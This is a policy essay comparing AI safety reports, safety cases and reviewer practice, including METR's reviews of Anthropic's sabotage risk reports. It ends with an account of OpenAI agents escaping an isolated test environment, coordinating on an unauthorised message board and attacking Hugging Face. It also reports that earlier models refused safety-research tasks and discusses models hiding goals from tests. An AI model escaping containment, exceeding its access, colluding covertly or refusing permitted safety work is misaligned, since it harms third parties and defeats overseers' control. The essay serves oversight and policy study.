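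This is accurate, but readers can't tell whether 9 is low enough. The developer leaves out the names of the exercises and any transcript that contains a working attack. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. The developer must still describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The developer's risk report covers version 3.2, an earlier version and an unreleased successor. It includes a shorter version of the argument about analysts and adds a judgement that the overall cyber risk is "low". No law sets the report's contents, so the developer could instead leave cyberattacks out of its main threat models, as Anthropic did in August.

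| Item | Safety case | Model Report | Transparency report | Risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' score of 13 | Main evidence | Reused | Probably not needed | Reused |
| Apprentices' score of 20 | Reused as the comparison | Reused as the human baseline | Left out | Reused |
| Model's score of 9 alone | Evidence for a separate claim | Reused | Added in summary | Reused |
| Transcripts | All, in the evidence file | At least five random ones | Left out | Left out |
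| Why the exercises predict real attacks | Full argument | Reused to show that the test is valid | Left out | Reused without sensitive details |
| Reviewer's 60% | Included | A mention if it informed the decision, with the number optional | Left out | Optional |
| Failure at a score of 16 | Included | Reused | Left out | Optional |

The reviewer's doubt is probably the most useful item for someone deciding whether to release the model, but neither legal report has to explain it.

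### Three attempts at a mapping

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, serves as both the company's California framework and the public summary of its EU Framework. OpenAI also treats the Model Report and the California transparency report as the same document. But the AI Office has to receive the full Model Report, and California requires the transparency report to be published, so a single file can meet both requirements only if the Model Report contains nothing secret. In practice, OpenAI presumably needs a full version and a public one.

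OpenAI sensibly uses broad definitions of the main risks. Its cyber category follows the Code and covers help for human attackers. Its loss-of-control category adds California's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. If OpenAI includes its reasons for accepting a risk in the public version, Californians will get an explanation that their law doesn't clearly require.

The combined framework is weakest on harmful manipulation, which METR's *frontier ai regulations* lists under the Code but not under California's law. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for manipulation, although it publishes three each for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing before release. That may be true, but the Code has no exemption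 on that basis. The full EU Framework could contain tiers that the public version omits.

Some of OpenAI's wording is also weaker than the Code's. Under the Code, a company can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed. OpenAI's version mentions only material changes to capabilities. Giving a model access to customers' bank accounts, for example, would end the Code's exemption even if the model became no more capable. However, OpenAI separately promises to update the report when new uses materially increase the risk. The Code also requires independent outside evaluations, with two exceptions, while OpenAI's framework says the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI may do more in practice than this text commits it to.

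METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses a key to mark whether each passage comes from the Code or AI Act, from California's law, or from neither. The August version drew mainly on the Code, and the November version added California's requirements and a section on risk reports for internal use. If California changed its law, a company using this method could quickly find the passages to revise.

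The key shows why each passage is included, but not what evidence supports it. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either set of rules, and says it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied the example would still have to write the safety argument.

METR's example also shows that thresholds can be hard to compare. One of its August cyber tiers applies when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Nobody can convert the invented developer's 13 out of 40 into that measure without knowing how long its exercises take an expert. Two companies could both have a "tier 2" for cyberattacks and mean very different levels of danger.

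In July 2025 Stelling and colleagues compared the Code's safety measures with what companies had already published. For each measure, they searched more than a dozen companies' frameworks, model cards and similar documents for relevant passages. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures, which suggests that much of the Code was familiar to the industry. But a company can describe a measure without carrying it out well, and the comparison did not assess legal compliance. It also matched passages to each measure separately, so it couldn't show whether a company's passages together formed an argument.

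Sections with similar headings can also cover different subjects. METR notes in its comparison of company policies that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophic ones. Their risk assessments may therefore cover different risks from OpenAI's.

### Keeping one evidence file

A developer that writes the shortest report first will keep finding that it needs records it didn't save. It is safer to begin with the evidence and the safety case, then draw the reports from them:

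1. Store each test once, under its own number. Record the model version, date, prompts, tools, scoring rule and testers, and keep every transcript, including those of failed runs.
2. Collect evidence for every harm that any of the reports covers. For the invented developer, this means testing both the analysts with the model and the model alone.
3. Write the safety case. Link each claim to numbered evidence and state why the evidence supports it.
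4. Mark who may see each item, such as the AI Office, an Illinois auditor or the public.
5. Approve a dated version of the case before deciding on release, and draw all the reports from that version.
6. For each report, keep a list of what was left out and the reason.
7. Check the finished reports against the case. If the case gives 70% to 85% confidence in a claim, a report shouldn't state that tests "prove" it.
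8. When evidence changes, follow the links to every claim and report that uses it.

Suppose the developer discovers a scoring error, and the analysts' true score is 17 instead of 13. The claim still appears to hold, because apprentices scored 20. But 17 plus the margin of 4 is 21, which puts the model in tier 3. The developer has to update its Model Report and apply stronger safeguards, and it should correct its risk report. If the error didn't affect the model's own score of 9, the transparency report remains accurate. Without the links, staff would have to search every document for the old score and might miss places where they had used it without quoting it.

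The European Commission's Chapter allows this arrangement but doesn't require it. Signatories must keep their main technical documentation for at least ten years after release. They can leave some other records in different places and compile them only if the AI Office asks, though the transcripts may be gone by then. A Model Report can also refer to information the company has already sent to the Office, so numbered evidence would save some copying.

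A scoring error in the shared file will appear in all four documents, and their agreement could look like confirmation. Someone outside the original team should rescore a sample of the transcripts before the developer writes any reports from them.

Staff may also hesitate to record doubts in a file that a regulator could demand. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could help by giving a similar assurance about doubts recorded in a safety case, because otherwise candid developers would have more to fear from an investigation than less candid ones.

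### When one document should count as another

Two documents should count as equivalent only for a particular purpose. A published Model Report could replace a California transparency report if the company added a few details, such as the model's release date and the company's contact information. The transparency report couldn't replace the Model Report, because it has no justification or failure conditions. A safety case could replace only the justification in a Model Report.

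The European Commission's Chapter leaves some room for alternatives. Its recitals, which explain the Code rather than impose duties, say companies may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the same ground. They also favour recognizing more efficient methods whose safety outcomes are at least as good. But a company has to demonstrate those outcomes, so it would still need to argue from evidence to a claim about safety.

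The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, prescribes how to structure the argument but doesn't set standards for its quality. A regulator could reasonably ask for that structure along with the Code's standards for the quality of tests, since the Code doesn't prescribe one. Certification under a management standard such as ISO 42001, which OpenAI lists among its influences, is a weaker substitute because it concerns how a company organizes its AI work and can't establish that a particular version of a model is safe.

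A harmonised European standard would matter more than either, because companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, began their work under the AI Act with high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. If they write a standard for general-purpose models, it could require companies to link each piece of evidence to a claim. If they copy only the Code's reporting list, companies will gain legal certainty without having to improve their arguments.

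American states already have a test for equivalence. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three state frontier AI laws let developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency will consult the Attorney General and list the qualifying federal rules on its website. The agency has to consider incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits, so quick incident reports can't make up for missing audits. The test is a good way to compare rules, but developers can't use it for an EU Model Report because the Code isn't a federal standard.

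A federal law could also replace state duties with something quite different. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Registered outsiders would regularly review each developer and its models, which is more than California requires. But to stop a model, the Department of Commerce would have to convince a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a major disaster. A safety case regime instead requires the developer to show that the model is safe, so the two should not be treated as equivalent even if the paperwork looks similar.

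### Common standards and the weakest standard

The largest developers may soon write common standards themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

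*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the Authority's planned subjects as testing before release, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies have not said what powers it would have to enforce its standards. They based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under government oversight, an important feature that the Authority would lack.

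An earlier proposal was stronger. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called in July for a body with government backing and a mostly independent board. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and might later have to pass the body's tests before selling them in America. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that planners of the newer proposal were still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, and some people feared that the standards would keep competitors out.

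Common standards could still save a lot of work. If the Authority settled how to count cheating in a test and what to record about each run, a developer could send the same test report to California and Brussels. Governments could also compare models more easily. The text announced in Paris on 9 November takes a small step in this direction by providing for a public directory of non-sensitive evaluation results, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The announcement included no timetable or penalties.

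The danger is that a company will choose the easiest document that every authority accepts. For example, if the EU accepted California's transparency report in place of a Model Report, developers would no longer have to justify their risks to the AI Office. A standard written by the companies it covers could have the same effect, particularly if meeting it became the definition of "acceptable", because the Authority's founders would then decide how much evidence their own products need.

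Duplication also helps because separate reviewers can catch different mistakes. Suppose each of three regulators has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety argument. If they work independently, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will notice it, compared with 30% if a single regulator reviews the argument for all three. But if three understaffed offices each had a 10% chance, their combined chance would be about 27%, slightly worse than that of one well-staffed office. The case for a shared review is therefore strongest where qualified reviewers are scarce, as they probably are in AI.

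Authorities can more easily justify sharing evidence than accepting each other's decisions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the rules use similar tools, such as risk assessment and public disclosure, but differ over what to govern. Authorities with different aims can use the same transcripts and test reports and still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. An authority could also accept a document that meets stricter requirements than its own, but not one that meets weaker requirements. A developer would then save the most work by preparing its strictest document well, instead of looking for the least demanding one that every authority will accept.

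## Reviewing a safety case and keeping it up to date

A developer can prepare a safety case carefully and still miss a hazard or trust a weak test, so someone else has to examine the argument. That review has to be more careful than the one the adviser gave the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. The reviewer needs a procedure and enough access to follow it, and someone has to repeat the review when the model or the evidence changes.

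### Five steps for a reviewer

Suppose an outside reviewer receives the invented developer's case that version 3.2 doesn't make a data analyst as good at hacking as an apprentice. She might proceed like this:

1. Check the scope. She compares the version, tools and users in the case with what the developer is about to release. For this she needs the release plan and the actual settings, because a case written for two tools doesn't cover a launch with three.
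2. Look for missing hazards. She writes her own list before reading the developer's, since gaps are harder to notice afterwards. She needs incident logs, interviews with staff, and a description of how the company itself uses the model.
3. Attack each inference. At every step she asks how the evidence could be sound and the claim still false. She needs the unredacted argument and someone at the company who will answer her questions.
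4. Rerun selected evidence. She rescores transcripts that she picked herself and repeats a few tests with her own prompts. This step needs the most access, including all the transcripts, the model with its safeguards off, computing power and probably several weeks.
5. Record what would change the verdict. She writes down which later findings would make her withdraw her opinion. She needs the company to tell her about those findings, and the right to publish a new opinion.

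She can't rerun everything. Suppose the hacking study produced 400 transcripts and the testers scored 5% of them wrongly. If she rescores 60 chosen at random, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But rescoring doesn't test whether the exercises predict real attacks, which is the doubt that kept her confidence at 60%. So she should probably spend most of her time on the developer's comparison with twelve real break-ins.

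### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published unusually detailed reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR interviewed key staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the argument depended on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

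METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was that the model might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged separately whether each claim was true, how good the reasoning was, and whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, so a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still object to the argument for it.

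| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Its standard training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agrees | Misbehaviour in tests is weak evidence of some misaligned goals |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | Anthropic didn't specify how much misbehaviour would count as evidence |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | The model may recognise the tests |
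| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees, with significant issues | Anthropic hadn't measured hidden reasoning directly with strong elicitation |

METR's doubts about the alignment assessment also affected Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to harm, because each relied partly on that assessment. METR also noticed that the new report omitted an assumption stated in the 2025 report, that no other AI company used Claude on a large scale. If one did, the argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker.

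The review also shows why it helps to trace evidence to its source. Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher was a survey in which none of 16 staff believed it could do so within three months. At first, three of them had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up had put pressure on them. They may have misunderstood the question, but the survey result is much less reassuring once the reader knows about the changed answers.

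METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, so the review supports keeping the model available more strongly than it supports the decision to launch it.

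### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report but didn't use it. The only redaction was one minor issue, which METR reworded. Anthropic might have treated a harsher review differently. However, it had let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

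Some of the evidence remains private. METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic sent it explanations in correspondence. For example, an automated scan for training environments that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of them, and Anthropic described a basic human check of the ones it missed. Readers have to trust METR's judgement that this was good enough. When Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. It published both versions, and METR (2026) recommends the earlier one. This is good practice because readers can see what Anthropic had overlooked before anyone helped.

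Government institutes also test models. In its report, Anthropic says its earlier models sometimes refused to take part in AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Government institutes are more independent than contractors because they don't depend on developers for income. But they need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and testing a model isn't the same as reviewing the argument for releasing it.

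Outside evaluators could see more if they worked inside the company. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* had proposed a strong form of the idea, in which a publicly named outside team would have the same access as employees, sit outside the company's management, and write the risk report. Staff might stop writing down bad news where the outsiders could read it. The evaluators' independence will depend on who pays them, who can remove them, and whether they can publish without permission.

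The White House accord that six companies signed later that month calls for an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so an auditor who displeases a company would have less protection than one working under the Illinois law.

### Greenblatt's objection

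All of this assumes that a developer can write a good case and would act on a bad review. Ryan Greenblatt doubts both in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. By "high-assurance" he means a structured, auditable argument that the company is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests a limit of 0.25% on the total chance over the company's lifetime. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, he thinks it is less than 20% likely to make such a case.

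One reason is security, since the company would have to protect its model's weights against the most determined operations of the most capable states. He thinks no AI company is likely to manage this in that time. Another reason is scheming. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which he thinks only about 15% likely, he might still put the chance of scheming at 3%. The company would then need further arguments strong enough to cut the risk about twelvefold. He sees perhaps a 40% chance that control measures couldn't cut it even tenfold at a cost the company could bear.

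Earlier AI systems might speed up the safety research. Greenblatt estimates, optimistically, that they could add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times as fast, and the company would first need good evidence that these systems weren't sabotaging the work.

He also expects a company that couldn't make its safety case to go ahead anyway, because a pause might have to last many years and rivals would overtake it. In many circumstances he wouldn't even want the more responsible companies to pause, because they could use their models to reduce the danger from others. He thinks most companies' leaders would find that reasoning persuasive, including leaders of companies he considers less responsible.

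He also argues in the Redwood Research article that writing a safety case biases its authors towards finding the model safe, as Nancy Leveson had warned. He thinks the effect is worse when the company would release the model regardless and wants to look good. He prefers a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents and staff views, and doesn't have to state a level of risk.

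### Replies, and teams that argue the other side

Greenblatt himself presents one reply, which is that developers should bear the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is scarce, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them, so without that burden the lack of evidence will count in favour of carrying on. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out that a case is poor would lead anyone to take strong action.

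Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, argues in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that they help researchers. Thinking about them made him take seriously the rare faults that tests can miss. For example, one copy of a model might turn hostile and send all the other copies the argument that persuaded it. Clymer concluded that developers may need a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. He still thinks risk reports are the better near-term policy, because safety cases take more work and would restrict development more.

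Greenblatt and Clymer disagree less than they appear to. If Greenblatt's forecast is right, most safety cases for very powerful AI will fail, but a failed case is useful if someone outside the company can act on it. If no one can, his objection is strong. METR was uncertain about one of the four central claims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, and the model had been on the market for weeks by then.

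One way to counter the bias is to have a separate team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, for the reviewer to read alongside the safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggested this in 2024, and the International AI Safety Report later cited it. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and note that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea.

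This shows that the AI proposal's name was borrowed carelessly, but it is weak evidence against the proposal, because the Ministry rejected a different idea. The Nimrod inquiry wanted one document with a less complacent title, while the AI proposal calls for two documents written by teams with opposite jobs. The practical difficulties seem more serious. The opposing team needs the same access as the developer's own team, and its members may not argue very hard if the developer decides on their promotions. Greenblatt would allow a safety case as one part of a risk report that criticizes it, which might achieve much the same thing with less duplication.

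### Safety cases that reopen themselves

A safety case that is sound when approved can be wrong a week later. Haddon-Cave listed "shelf-ware", documents that nobody consulted once they were finished, among the faults of military safety cases. To keep AI safety cases current, Cârlan and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024) that developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a case and set a threshold for each. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the affected part of the case would automatically reopen for review.

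The invented developer might begin with these:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts with the model are no match for apprentices | Monthly retest with the newest prompts and tools | 16 of 40 exercises | Reopen the cyber argument and update the Model Report |
| The safeguards stop most misuse | Share of the red team's harmful requests that get useful answers | 1% | Restrict access until the red team has tested a repair |
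| Agents in isolated tests can't reach the internet | Connections to outside computers | One | Stop the tests and reopen the containment argument |

Linking these numbers to the claims they support matters more than automation. Most developers already collect some of them, but the person who sees an odd result may not know which claim it undermines. Under the European Code, many leading models need a new report every six months, but a network connection from a supposedly isolated test needs review sooner.

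Thresholds that are too sensitive may cause so many false alarms that staff start dismissing alarms. If a developer has 20 indicators and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any week, about a third of weeks will have at least one. The developer also has to decide beforehand what happens while a case is under review. If the model stays on sale until the review ends, the people who profit from it have little reason to finish the review quickly.

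Indicators can't detect a hazard that nobody thought to measure, and they become less useful once a developer trains its model to do well on them. After Opus 4.6, METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests that it never uses to improve a model. A dynamic case should take at least some of its indicators from tests like these.

### What failed in the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how such links might have helped. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software. In safety case terms, the tests relied on a claim that the agents inside them couldn't reach the internet or each other. The company's evidence for this claim was that it had "tested and validated" the isolated environment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

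The agents found flaws in the environment that nobody had known about. A reviewer could have questioned the inference without knowing about any particular flaw. The tests were meant to measure how well the models could break into software, but the containment relied on the models not being good enough to break out. OpenAI needed an environment that would contain the models even if they did better than anyone expected.

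Monitoring might have provided a second safeguard. OpenAI already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these evaluations. The models also lacked some protections that customers' versions have. In a test OpenAI later devised, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI could therefore learn little about a model's safety in a test from evidence about the released product.

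The evaluators may also have missed a hazard in the tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed the scoring system required more.

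An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed a few days later. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If there had been an indicator for outside connections with a threshold of one, the first forbidden connection would have reopened the containment argument in May. This is easy to say in hindsight, but the company had the observation and had no rule for who should be told about it.

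METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates cover the attack but exclude the warnings in May and the response on 5 July. The two groups could therefore examine what the agents did much more fully than why OpenAI had failed to stop them earlier.

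### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments and began teaching its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. It also changed who gets an alert and what they have to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new monitoring rules:

- Monitoring is compulsory for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra, it covers every use with tools.
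- The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Like a safety case, the 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on showing safety, since the activity stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. However, "expected to pause" is weaker than an automatic stop, and OpenAI says it is still working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

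To check the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the replay doesn't show how well the system would detect unfamiliar behaviour. It also doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

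A new incident in September, when a model reached the live internet during training, was a better test. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident again disproved the claim that OpenAI's models couldn't escape. The claim that OpenAI would notice an escape held up this time, although one quick detection can't show how many escapes the monitors miss.

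### The pauses

OpenAI slowed its work after both incidents. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

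These pauses count a little against Greenblatt's pessimism, since a leading company stopped work it considered valuable. But he had predicted that companies wouldn't pause merely because they lacked a good argument for safety, and OpenAI paused after its models had escaped. He had also accepted that clear evidence of danger might change companies' behaviour. A two-week pause is much shorter than the years he thinks a high-assurance case might need.

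It is unclear whether all the training that OpenAI paused in September has resumed. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which gives outsiders no threshold to check. Business Today reports that the company now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs. This suggests some training is under way, but it could just describe the rule that will apply when the runs restart.
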